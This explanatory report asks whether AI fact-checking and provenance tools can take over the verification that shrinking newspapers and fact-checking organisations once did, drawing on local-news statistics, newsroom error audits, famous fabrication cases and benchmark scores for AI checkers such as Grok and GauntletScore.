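# Can AI Systems Take Over the Verification Work of Editorial Gatekeepers?

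## What editorial gatekeepers did and why their work is shrinking

An editorial gatekeeper, such as a newspaper, magazine or broadcaster, decides what to publish, checks it first and answers for it afterwards. For much of the twentieth century, most news about public life reached people through these organisations, and many readers believed a report partly because a paper had printed it. Many are now closing or cutting the staff who did the checking. Meanwhile, engineers have built AI systems that check factual claims, and technology and media companies have developed provenance records, which are attached to a file and show where it came from and how it was changed. Whether such tools can take over from editors depends on what the editors' checking involved.

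### Selecting and verifying

Journalism scholars mostly use "gatekeeping" to mean choosing news. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) summarises gatekeeping theory as dealing with how journalists and their organisations select, order and frame information and make it visible. An editor who leads with the school budget and drops a zoning appeal is gatekeeping in this sense, whether or not anybody checked either story.

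Verifying claims is a different job from choosing what to publish, and many organisations do only one of them. Social media companies rank posts for millions of people but check almost none of them. Fact-checking organisations publish judgments on claims others have already made, but have no say in whether those claims appear. Newspapers did both jobs, which is partly why arguments about them get muddled. A reader who thinks editors chose the news badly and left out people they should have listened to can still have good reason to want someone to ring the source back to check a claim.

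The verification work has three parts: source verification, corrections, and reputational stakes. Source verification means confirming, before publication, that a source is who they claim to be and that evidence supports what they say. In a correction, the publisher publicly admits that it printed something wrong and supplies the right information. Reputational stakes are the consequences the publisher faces if a story under its name is wrong. It can lose readers and standing with other journalists, and it is sometimes sued. These stakes give editors a motive to check and correct stories properly.

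Sorrentino and colleagues describe what editors had in more general terms. They define editorial authority as three things held together: decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge people recognise as legitimate) and responsibility (who is accountable for the result). An invented but ordinary story shows how these correspond to the functions.

Suppose a woman who says she works in a county finance office sends a reporter a spreadsheet that seems to show the county paid a paving firm twice for the same road. The reporter calls the office on its public number to confirm that she works there, requests the payment records, and asks the firm and the county treasurer to respond to the allegation. An editor reads the draft and runs it on the front page. Two days later, the treasurer produces a bank statement showing that the firm had refunded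 one payment before the story ran, and the paper prints a correction.

The editor exercised decision rights in running the story and in putting it on page one. Decision rights help verification only by letting an editor hold a story until the calls are done. The paper's epistemic warrant comes from source verification, which here meant the phone calls and the records request. The rest falls under responsibility. The treasurer knew which editor to call, the editor had to reply, and the paper suffered some embarrassment in a town where people will remember it.

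"Warrant", as Sorrentino and colleagues use the word, concerns whose claims people *recognise* as legitimate, and people can recognise a claim as legitimate when nobody has checked it. The same review describes how large language models reproduce the phrasing and structure of professional news copy, so that journalists infer an editorial process that never took place. It also describes authority moving inward, as journalists defer to AI tools in their own workflow though no policy requires it, and outward, to the platforms and vendors that supply the tools. The framework is an interpretation of 209 publications, and its authors accept that another team might have organised the material differently. It is useful here for sorting the material, but it gives no evidence about how often any of this happens.

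### What is shrinking

The best-documented losses are in American local news, which Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism tracks county by county. Its researchers call a county a news desert when it has no source of professional, locally based news. They now count 238, which is 26 more than a year earlier, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). No other year in at least the past five has brought so large a rise. (Medill's 2025 total was 213, as What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) reported at the time, so the researchers have apparently revised the earlier figure by one.)

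The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, leaving around 5,400, 40% fewer than in 2004. Closures rose only slightly, from about 2.6 a week the previous year (136 in total) to about 2.8, although the article likens the past year to a stream becoming a raging river. The number of news deserts probably jumped because of which papers closed. In 2025, 1,524 counties had only one news source left, so a single closure could turn any of them into a desert.

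Counting closures also understates the loss of checking, because a paper can stay open with almost no staff. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Nationally, newspaper employment fell from 365,460 people in 2005 to 91,550 by the time of Medill's 2025 report (Fortune, 2025). Those totals include workers who aren't journalists. The closest measure for journalists is an index from Rebuild Local News, a coalition that lobbies for public support of local news, and the media database company Muck Rack. They estimate full-time equivalents from who publishes what and where. *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) gives 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 residents, compared with roughly 40 in 2002. The coalition warns that changes in method make year-to-year comparisons unsafe, but no plausible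 adjustment would make a fall of 81% small.

None of these counts separates the people who check copy from the people who write it, so individual newsrooms give a better view. In September 2026 McClatchy, a chain of 30 papers, laid off 10 of the Idaho Statesman's 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (2026). One editor cannot give every story the second reading that four could. The executive who explained the layoffs to staff listed "verification" among the company's investments. Editor & Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026) reports that by November McClatchy's executives were telling employees that local journalism was no longer a viable business model.

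Large papers have cut staff too. *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that the Post shed a third of its workforce in February 2026, which its executive editor called a "strategic reset" for competing in the era of AI. The plan included restructuring the editing staff.

Some of the loss does not appear in staff counts. The Colorado Sun, an online outlet, has no physical newsroom, and its editor says in *The Costs of the Newsroom Without the Room* (Spinner, 2026) that a reporter can no longer "roll up a chair" while an editor works through the story. That was one way reporters learned what an editor would question. The Sun has won national awards, which is a reason not to overstate this loss.

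Gatekeepers' work is shrinking mostly for financial reasons. Industry analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall about 5% this year, with print advertising slumping, and the price of newsprint rose nearly 18%. Web traffic to local papers has fallen by half, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Verification declined as the advertising that paid for it left, so the decline is not evidence that readers have found better checking elsewhere.

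### The fact-checking organisations

Fact-checking organisations, which might seem likely to take over this work, are also under strain. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which has kept a worldwide census since 2014, counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, the first time in the Lab's records that closures outnumbered openings three to one. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when the column's author took a buyout.

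Funding explains a good deal of this. For years Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid outside organisations to check posts on its platforms. It ended that programme in the United States in 2025. The International Fact-Checking Network, which maintains the field's code of principles, surveyed its members the following February, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) gives these results:

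| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |

The 2025 averages for all revenue sources add up to well over 100%, so they are a better guide to dependence than to the make-up of the field's income. When asked about their finances, 76% of organisations said they were vulnerable (67.2%) or in crisis (8.8%). The Network defined crisis as an immediate emergency, such as trouble meeting payroll or possible closure within six months.

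Meta may cut its funding for fact-checkers further. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, in 16 Latin American countries, and said it hoped to end the need for paid fact-checking there. It gave no timeline, and its Oversight Board objected (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

### Whether "collapse" is the right word

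Fact-checking work is not shrinking, at least so far. The number of projects worldwide has fallen about 6% from its peak of 464 in 2024, but the present 437 is still well over double the roughly 180 at the end of 2016. In the Network's survey, 62% of organisations said their audience grew in 2025, and 13.9% reported a decline. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a sense at the field's annual conference that the movement had survived.

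These figures make the field look somewhat healthier than it is. The Network surveyed current members in February 2026, so an organisation that had folded the year before could not report losing its audience. A count of projects also counts a team of forty the same as a team of two. And although fact-checkers' audiences grew, the organisations covered fewer topics. The share working on each topic fell in every category the survey listed, including climate science, where it fell from 75.2% to 55.5%.

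Local newspapers give less reason for optimism. Medill counts some 300 new local outlets in five years, 75 of them in the past year, and a few outlets are doing well. The Baltimore Banner, which launched in 2022, has 100 journalists. But closures outnumbered openings by 170 to 75, and most of the new digital sites are in cities and suburbs rather than in news deserts. The number of local journalists per head has fallen by four-fifths since 2002, so "collapse" seems a fair word for staffing, though thousands of papers still publish.

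Growth in fact-checking does not make up for the loss either. A fact-checker in Washington who rates a senator's claim about inflation will not call the county finance office before the paving story runs, and if the county has no local paper, there is probably no story to check.

### The replacement argument

If anyone can verify a claim by asking an AI system, why pay people to do it? Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026), in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, raise that question as part of a crisis of legitimacy for fact-checkers. Spelled out for gatekeepers in general, the case for replacement needs four premises:

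1. What gatekeepers contributed to readers' knowledge lay in source verification, corrections and reputational stakes.
2. Something other than the institutions that used to perform these functions can perform them.
3. AI and provenance systems can perform them well enough.
4. They can do so without concentrating epistemic authority, the standing to have one's word accepted as a reason to believe something without the hearer checking it.

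If all four premises hold and the tools are in place, readers lose little when a newspaper closes. But the premises may well hold for one function and fail for another. For example, a system that is good at comparing a claim with published documents might face no consequences for being wrong.

The claim about where gatekeepers' value lay is already doubtful for local news. In the first quarter of 2026, Rebuild Local News and Muck Rack found that 77% of US counties had no education article naming a local community. Readers there lack the reporting itself, which checking cannot supply. Defenders of replacement can concede this and narrow their argument to claims that somebody has already made.

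Fact-checking organisations are the best evidence that gatekeeping functions can be carried out outside newsrooms, as they have been doing this for years. But they took on only the part of the work that deals with public statements. That doesn't cover the woman with the spreadsheet, who may have come forward because the newspaper had promised not to print her name and had a history of keeping such promises. To get her evidence, an AI system would need a similar history or would have to rely on the newspaper's.

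Whether AI verifies claims "well enough" should be judged against editors as they actually worked, including the errors they printed and the corrections they never made. In a news desert the standard is lower, because the alternative is no checking at all. Of the fact-checking organisations surveyed, 53.3% have built AI into their work, but the share expecting it to take the leading role within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. Fact-checkers have jobs to protect, but they also know the tools from daily use. In an editorial introducing other people's research, Stremlau and colleagues conclude that AI does not easily reproduce fact-checkers' judgement, contextual knowledge and public accountability. The study in that issue that deals most directly with AI tools is based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, which are evidence of what practitioners think. Accuracy tests are needed to establish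 whether they are right.

The worry about concentration comes from the high fixed costs of frontier AI. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that these costs leave effective control with a small number of organisations, and that small newsrooms are the least able to resist dependence on them. A single widely used model can give the same wrong answer everywhere on the same day, whereas thousands of newspapers made their mistakes more or less separately. Newspapers could have monopolies too, but these were local. In a county with one newspaper, one editor decided what counted as established and a reader who doubted it had few places to turn, though the editor's authority ended roughly at the county line.

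## How newsrooms verified sources, and how often they got facts wrong

In the invented paving story, the reporter phoned the county finance office before believing the woman with the spreadsheet. Most newsrooms would recognise that call as part of a verification routine, though few followed the whole routine on an ordinary day. Researchers have watched reporters and checkers at work, asked them what they verify, and sent thousands of published stories to the people quoted in them to count the mistakes.

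### From tip to print

The reporter first establishes who the source is, using the office's public number because a number the woman supplied could belong to anyone. The reporter then asks how she knows about the payments. If she processed them herself, she is a witness, but if a colleague told her about them, the reporter needs to talk to the colleague.

The reporter then looks for a second source, who has to be independent of the first. A co-worker who has seen the same spreadsheet can confirm only that it exists, while someone at the bank who handled the transfers could confirm that the county paid twice. Documents can also confirm a claim, without depending on anyone's memory, and public ones have become easy to get. Tom Kearney, a veteran New England editor, says in the Concord Monitor that reporters can check facts far better now than 40 years ago.

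The reporter also puts the allegation to the people it accuses. This is partly for fairness, but it is also a good way to catch a mistake, since the accused often hold the record that would clear them. It works only if they find the record in time, and the county treasurer found the bank statement two days late.

The draft then goes to an editor, who asks what supports each claim, and to a copy desk, which looks for misspellings, bad arithmetic and contradictions. A lawyer reads it if somebody might sue. Sociologist Gaye Tuchman's *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of a 1972 article, describes this review at a daily paper with a circulation of about 250,000. In one case, a landlord whose tenants had gone days without heat claimed to have sent someone to fix the boiler. The city editor phoned the building, learned that nobody was working on it, and added that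 to the story. Even then, a more senior editor wanted statements from more tenants before running it.

Newspapers often published stories online without copy-editing them. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, describes in Nieman Reports a survey of 155 US newspapers by his colleague John Russial. Only half always copy-edited what they posted online, and a quarter of the larger papers never did.

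### Newspaper reporters and magazine checkers

At a newspaper, the reporter who gathers the facts also does most of the checking. Editors question the reporter but seldom call the reporter's sources. Many American magazines have someone else check the facts. For *Where Do Facts Matter?*, Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin (2018) interviewed research editors, as magazines often call their fact-checkers, at 11 prominent titles. The writer gives the checker notes, recordings, documents and contact details for everyone quoted, and the checker more or less reports the story again. Checkers ask sources about the facts in a quotation but don't usually read it back, because that invites the source to rewrite it. They also compare the quotation with the transcript to make sure the writer hasn't combined separate remarks.

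The New Yorker's famous fact-checkers go through every word, including poems, fiction and captions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How fact checking and reporting mix* (2020). Peter Canby, who long ran the department, told Columbia Journalism Review that names and dates are simpler to check than "fact-based opinions", where each fact may be right but the argument leaves out something important. The work is laborious. A checker found 79 errors in the draft of *Vaunted* (Helfand, 2025), the magazine's article about the department, and spent perhaps a dozen hours on the phone with Helfand.

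One early study gives a better idea of what such checkers find. In 1986 and 1987 Susan Shapiro spent five weeks watching 13 checkers work through 15 stories at two newsmagazines and a sports magazine. As Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin summarise it, Shapiro sorted the points the checkers stopped to examine by how objective they were:

| Kind of point | Share of points examined | Share the checkers passed as correct |
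|---|---|---|
| Objective | 16% | 80% |
| Relatively objective | 35% | 78% |
| Less objective | 24% | 53% |
| Subjective (inferences, generalisations, interpretation) | 25% | 43% |

The checkers passed about 64% of the points they examined (the average of the last column, weighted by the middle one), and the rest needed at least some attention. A quick check of names and dates would have missed the kinds of statement most likely to need changing. These figures cover only what the checkers examined, so they don't measure how many errors still reached print.

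Shapiro also found that most of these stories were written, edited and checked within 48 hours of publication. The method therefore requires staff more than time, and magazines have cut staff. Most of the research editors whom Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin interviewed in 2016 had a half or a third as many checkers as before. One said the magazine no longer followed its old rule of three good sources for every fact. Eight of the 11 magazines did not routinely check material they published only online, and the other three gave it an abbreviated check. The researchers had picked magazines with strong reputations for checking, so the average magazine probably did less.

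### What reporters took on trust

Newspaper reporters have never tried to check everything. In a study that Poynter (2013) describes, Ivor Shapiro, Colette Brin and two colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian journalists about particular stories they had written. Nearly all asked sources to spell their names, but their other practices varied widely. Some recorded and transcribed interviews, while others rarely used a recorder. They mostly trusted what sources said about their own pasts, often because they had no practical way to check it. They sometimes printed a factual statement from a single source, with or without attribution.

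The researchers concluded that journalists check a small, easily checkable fact, and "a larger but greyer assertion, not so much", unless it is defamatory. They relied only on the journalists' own accounts, and half the interviewees had recently won awards, so ordinary practice may well be less thorough.

Reporters also defer to people with credentials. Jack Fuller, a former newspaper editor and publisher, admits in *News Values* that journalists "commonly rely blindly" on scientists, economists and other experts while claiming to be sceptics. Reporters treat news agencies and press offices similarly. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reviews German research which found that most factual errors in agency copy were already in the press releases the agencies worked from. About 90% of agency news was correct, but newspapers repeated the agencies'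 mistakes instead of catching them.

In Tuchman's explanation of this uneven effort, journalists work under the threat of missed deadlines, reprimands from superiors and libel suits, so they need to be able to show that they behaved properly. Tuchman argues that the routines they call objectivity partly serve that purpose. Suppose a senator says the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in a certain type of missile. A reporter cannot find out by deadline whether this is true, but can be sure that the senator said it, and journalists treat the fact that he said it as reportable even if the claim is false. To avoid looking partisan, the reporter also gets a statement from the defence secretary, prints both and leaves readers to decide. This gives the reporter a defence against the charge of bias but doesn't tell readers whether the senator is right.

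Tuchman calls such a procedure a "strategic ritual", where a ritual is a routine with little or only indirect bearing on its stated purpose, though it may still be the best means anyone has. The routines still have some value, since quoting the other side sometimes brings out a fact that settles the matter. Tuchman watched one newspaper and drew mostly on editors' complaints about stories, because editors seldom explained what they liked. This may make the defensive motive look stronger than it was. But the distinction between "A" and "somebody said A" matters for any count of newspaper errors, because a senator who was wrong but quoted correctly will report no error.

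### A story that no one else could check

On 28 September 1980 the Washington Post printed "Jimmy's World", a front-page story by Janet Cooke about an eight-year-old heroin addict in Washington. City officials and police searched for the boy but did not find him. The Post stood by the story and entered it for a Pulitzer Prize, which it won in April 1981. Reporters and editors elsewhere then noticed that the biography published with the prize did not match Cooke's education record. When Post editors questioned her, Cooke admitted that Jimmy did not exist, and the paper returned the prize. The case was prominent enough that *Good News, Bad News* (Iggers, 1999) has a chapter titled "Journalism Since Cooke".

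The Post's ombudsman, Bill Green, published a long account of what had gone wrong. Several experienced editors had reviewed the story. But Cooke had said that the family needed anonymity and that a drug dealer had threatened her, and her editor did not insist on learning who the boy and his mother were. Verification therefore failed at the first step, confirming that the source is who the reporter says. Everyone who handled the story after Cooke was judging whether the text was plausible and well written, and an invented story can be both. When the editors finally checked her education, which they could verify independently, they learned within days that the story was invented.

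A magazine checker would have asked for the mother's phone number. Checking with sources this way is an advantage, but it has also failed. Der Spiegel has had a checking department since the 1950s, yet in 2018 it disclosed that its reporter Claas Relotius had been inventing people and scenes for years. His colleague Juan Moreno exposed him by visiting men Relotius claimed to have interviewed, who said they had never met him.

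Editors who judge claims by plausibility also reject true ones. At Tuchman's newspaper in 1968, a political writer reported that President Johnson had come out of the New Hampshire primary badly damaged. An editor cut the line, reasoning that a sitting president controls his party and that the writer had not backed the claim with facts. The writer also bet that Johnson would not run in November. The editor dismissed this as wishful thinking, but Johnson withdrew that March.

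### Maier's audit

Researchers have mostly measured how often newspapers got things wrong by asking the people named in the stories. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota began this in 1936 by mailing clippings from three Minneapolis papers to people named in them. In the largest such study, published in 2005, Maier sent each of 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers, ranging from the Aberdeen American News to the Philadelphia Inquirer, to a source named in it. He asked the sources to mark any errors on a list of types and rate how serious they were, and 3,287 (68%) responded.

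Sources found at least one error in 61% of these local news and feature stories, an average of 1.36 errors per story. The 61% includes "subjective" errors, where the facts are correct but the source thinks the story misleads, for example by leaving something out. Sources found "hard" factual errors, such as wrong names, numbers or quotations, in 48% of the stories. The best of the 14 papers had factual errors in 42% of its stories and the worst in 57%. Even if every story whose source didn't reply was free of errors, about a third of all 4,800 would have contained a factual error.

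Maier's table of eight audits between 1936 and 2005, reproduced by the data journalist Jonathan Stray, shows error rates from 41% to 61%, with no clear improvement. The apparent rise to 61% may partly reflect a change in the questionnaires, because researchers only began separating factual from subjective errors in 1967. Maier's rate for factual errors alone was 48%, close to Charnley's original 46%.

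Porlezza and colleagues repeated the audit with five regional papers in Switzerland and five in Italy:

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories sent out | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stories returned | 3,287 | 504 | 154 |
| With a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| With a subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Average severity of factual errors (1 minor, 7 major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
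| Sources' rating of the paper's credibility (out of 7) | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

So few Italian sources responded that the Italian error rate means little. The Swiss result is more reliable but harder to interpret. Swiss papers may have been less accurate than American ones, because Swiss reporters tend to review each other's work, whereas at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story. But Swiss sources also rated the errors as less serious and trusted their papers more, which suggests that they reported minor errors American sources would have ignored. Porlezza and colleagues decline to rank the countries. More usefully, they found that the most common mistakes were much the same in both countries, with misquotations and wrong headlines the most frequent factual errors.

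### Who decides what counts as an error

Journalists have tended to reject these results. The founder of MediaBugs, a site where readers could report news errors, recalls in MediaShift (2011) being told "those aren't real errors". The objection has some merit, because in these audits the source decides what counts as an error. A mayor may well say that an unflattering story distorted the mayor's views.

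In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) asked sources to review 270 stories from two San Jose papers. The sources reported errors in 47% of them. Tillinghast then showed these claims to the 47 reporters responsible. Excluding headlines, the reporters disputed 78% of 200 alleged errors. They accepted 46% of the alleged factual errors but only 5% of those that were matters of judgement.

That leaves about 44 errors that both sources and reporters accepted. Tillinghast concludes that even reporters admit to mistakes in two out of every ten stories, but this is slightly too high, because 44 errors can affect at most 44 of the 270 stories, or 16%. The true rate in San Jose was probably between 16% and 47%, because reporters have reasons to deny mistakes. Reporters over 35 accepted 40% of the claims against them, while younger reporters accepted 14%, a gap that is hard to explain if the sources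 were wrong.

Maier's "hard" category is also less objective than its name suggests, because it includes misquotations, which sources reported in 21% of US stories. Nobody can settle a dispute over a quotation without a recording, and Tillinghast had moved misquotations to the subjective group after finding that most of these complaints were about judgement.

The method also misses some errors. Sources can judge only the part of a story they know about, and they are unlikely to report a falsehood they supplied themselves. When Maier asked what had caused the errors, sources most often said that the reporter had not understood the subject. They blamed misinformation from a source in 0.9% of cases. A survey of sources could not have caught Cooke's fabrication either, because Jimmy's mother did not exist.

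An independent check would avoid both problems. Porlezza and colleagues describe one from Ireland in 2009, in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%), close to the rate that sources report elsewhere. The sample is small, but the similar rate is some evidence that oversensitive sources did not produce the American figure.

### Slips and errors that mislead

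Most of these errors were small. American sources rated factual errors an average of 2.8 on the seven-point scale, and Slate reported that most factual errors in a follow-up study by Maier were things like a wrong title or age. In Ireland, only 3.4% of the sources surveyed called the errors they found serious. Maier's audit therefore does not show that half of all newspaper stories misinformed their readers.

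The severity scores are also biased, because the people who gave them were in the stories. Swiss sources rated a wrong name as the worst factual error, at 3.6, and scored missing "essential information" at 2.7. Missing information is more likely than a wrong name to mislead a reader, and American sources reported it in 28% of stories and Swiss sources in 35%. The paving story would mislead readers even if every figure in the spreadsheet were right, because it left out the refund.

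Newspapers also seem to have been most accurate where they checked most. The Canadian journalists said they took most care over names, and American sources reported a wrong name in only 3.4% of stories (they marked misspellings, which may include some names, in another 10%). The journalists said they handled quotations much less consistently, and misquotation was the most common factual error. This comparison is only suggestive because it spans different countries and decades.

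### The standard for a replacement

An AI system held to the standard of actual newsroom practice would not need to find three good sources for every fact, since even a leading magazine no longer tries to. In Maier's follow-up, newspapers corrected only about 2% of flawed stories.

This standard is lower than journalists' codes of ethics imply, but on routine facts it is higher than "an error in every other story" suggests. Maier counted errors per story, whereas developers usually score AI checkers per claim. If a typical local story contains 40 checkable claims, which is only a guess, 1.36 errors per story means about 97% of the claims were right. A system that got 90% of claims right would average four errors in the same story, and if its errors were independent, about 98% of stories would contain at least one.

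The standard is much lower for less clear-cut claims, which reporters often printed on one person's word. A system that reliably compared these claims with other evidence would improve on ordinary practice. Newsrooms have a mixed record with confidential sources, but the test is fairly clear. Someone other than the reporter has to establish that the source exists and was in a position to know.

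## How AI systems check a claim, and how often they are right

An AI fact-checker takes an existing claim and looks for evidence for or against it. Most systems follow roughly the same steps as a human checker. They pick out a claim, split it into parts, search for documents, weigh what they find, reach a verdict and write an explanation. In tests from 2026, the best systems were almost always right when two linked documents settled a question, but they reproduced less than half of what medical experts had concluded from a body of research.

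### From a post to a verdict

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026), a media-literacy researcher with about eight years' experience building automated fact-checkers, describes leaving an AI agent to work overnight on 82 photos from X, some authentic and some fake. One of the posts showed two children in a shop. According to the post, they were Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying the video game San Andreas in 2004, and the two stars had recreated the outing in 2026.

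Someone has to choose which claims to check, and in this case Caulfield did. Fact-checkers look for claims that are specific enough to test and harmful enough to matter. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn such criteria into 1-to-5 scores that an AI model can assign, though they note that researchers have never agreed on a definition of "check-worthy". The Bieber post would score high on checkability and low on harm, so a newsroom with one checker would probably skip it. An agent that works overnight has time to check it anyway.

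On X, users choose which claims to check by tagging Grok, the platform's AI assistant, under a post, and it usually answers within seconds. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled prompts from spring 2025 and found that about 18% were requests to verify something. Users pick different claims than professional fact-checkers do. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a true or false verdict, it called 51.4% of the posts true, whereas only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' carry a verdict of true or mostly true. An AI checker therefore has to be good at confirming true claims, which a test made up of famous hoaxes cannot measure.

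The next step is to split the claim into parts, because they can get different verdicts. The Bieber post makes at least three claims: that the picture is a photograph, that it shows Bieber and Gomez, and that it dates from 2004. Another picture in Caulfield's batch showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened, and the post said the brace caused his death. According to the finished check, someone had made or edited the picture with AI, Kennedy did wear a brace, and experts dispute its role in his death. A single verdict of "false" would have misled readers about the brace.

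The agent then searched for evidence, a step engineers call retrieval. It found the two Bieber pictures together in a post from 19 November. It found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, which puts their first meeting around 2009. It also picked out green Xbox copies of the game behind the boy, and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops on 7 June 2005. (An AI system that wrote Community Notes during a three-month field test likewise searched both the web and X itself, according to an abstract that Human Progress quotes.)

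Systems weigh evidence in different ways. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that puts each part of a claim to AI models from different companies. It counts evidence with a shared origin only once, as a careful reporter would. It accepts a contradiction only if two of the models agree on it.

In the Bieber check, the interview and the release date have separate origins, but they support different conclusions. The interview alone shows that the two did not go shopping together in 2004. Neither finding shows that the picture is synthetic, since a real photo of two other children in 2006 would fit both. The agent's only evidence that the picture was synthetic was the distorted lettering on the game cases, which it treated as suggestive. Caulfield knew it was synthetic because it carries SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, which the agent could not read.

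The agent concluded that the shopping trip was fabricated and that the maker of the picture was unknown. A checker also needs to be able to label a claim unresolved. Huang and colleagues had AI models write misleading articles, some of which cited real institutions. Their checking agent could not resolve some of the claims without an expert or unpublished data. Checking the articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing them.

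Finally, the agent wrote two short paragraphs with links to its evidence, so that a reader can repeat the check. Grok usually doesn't name or link its sources. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers did, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Writing the explanation can also introduce errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard that tracks how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document they are given. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

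Caulfield was impressed enough to write that manual fact-checking is over. He expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising AI systems that check claims in batches. He also says that the output "requires human validation", so he is roughly predicting that people will stop doing the searching but still approve the results.

His post is weak evidence about accuracy, though. He read all 82 reports and called them brilliant, but he was judging his own tool and doesn't say how many verdicts were wrong. Many of the reports also drew on older fact-checks of the same or a similar photo. Human fact-checkers do this too, but it makes the run a weaker test of how well the agent handles new material.

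### What the scores measure

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match an answer key. Bobek and colleagues cite a figure of about 69% for language models in 2023, now outdated. Accuracy can mislead when most claims are true. If 95 claims out of 100 are true, a system that answers "true" every time is 95% accurate, even though it detects no false claims. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of true claims a system gets right and the share of false claims it gets right. This system scores 100% on true claims and 0% on false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

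Researchers use F1 when a system has to find things or write them. It combines precision, the share of what the system returned that is right, with recall, the share of what it should have returned that it did return. Suppose an article contains 12 false claims, and a checker flags 8 claims, of which 6 really are false:

- Precision is 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is 6/12 = 0.50.
- F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60.

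F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A checker that flagged every claim in the article would have perfect recall, but its low precision would keep its F1 low.

When there is no answer key, researchers measure how often the system agrees with professionals. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. In one part of a health study described below, two doctors gave the same label to 69% of the facts they judged, and chance alone would have produced about 36%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, so the doctors' kappa was (69 − 36)/(100 − 36), or about 0.52.

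### How often professionals agree

Agreement with professional fact-checkers is a less reliable measure of an AI system's accuracy when the fact-checkers disagree with one another. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared the AI assistants on X with human fact-checkers. In the version Rand announced in February 2026, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's assistant 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

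The gap later almost disappeared. Wack and Warren report the study's figures for 188 posts rated by three hired professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point difference is far too small to be meaningful.

This doesn't show that Grok-3 was as accurate as a professional. Two fact-checkers may differ over whether a post is false or merely misleading, while an AI system may call a false post true. A simple agreement rate gives both disagreements equal weight. The reason the professionals disagreed also matters, because low agreement among them could just mean that the researchers had hired careless people.

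Earlier studies suggest that carelessness is not the main reason. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen and colleagues (2021) also hired three professionals, gave them up to 30 minutes per article and had them discuss their differences after a trial round. The discussion revealed "real, reasoned disagreements, rather than misunderstandings or sloppiness".

Established organisations agree more, at least on whether a claim is false. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the Washington Post and PolitiFact handled false and misleading statements by Donald Trump during his first presidency. The Post had checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. Fact-checkers mostly select claims they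 suspect are false, so near-complete agreement on falsity is less impressive than it sounds.

The San Jose reporters in Tillinghast's study made a similar distinction, conceding far more errors of fact than of judgement. People agree fairly well about whether a statement is wrong but much less about how wrong it is, so any checker will score worse on a finer scale. That is one reason to expect low scores in the experiment described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, where 15 models had to match PolitiFact's six labels.

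### Comparing a claim with a supplied document

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, tests the narrowest version of the task, in which the system doesn't have to search for evidence. The system gets a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. The test set contains 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. In November 2026, GauntletScore reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson, who tested GauntletScore, work for the company that makes it, but they ran the test once, on a frozen version, and released every prediction.

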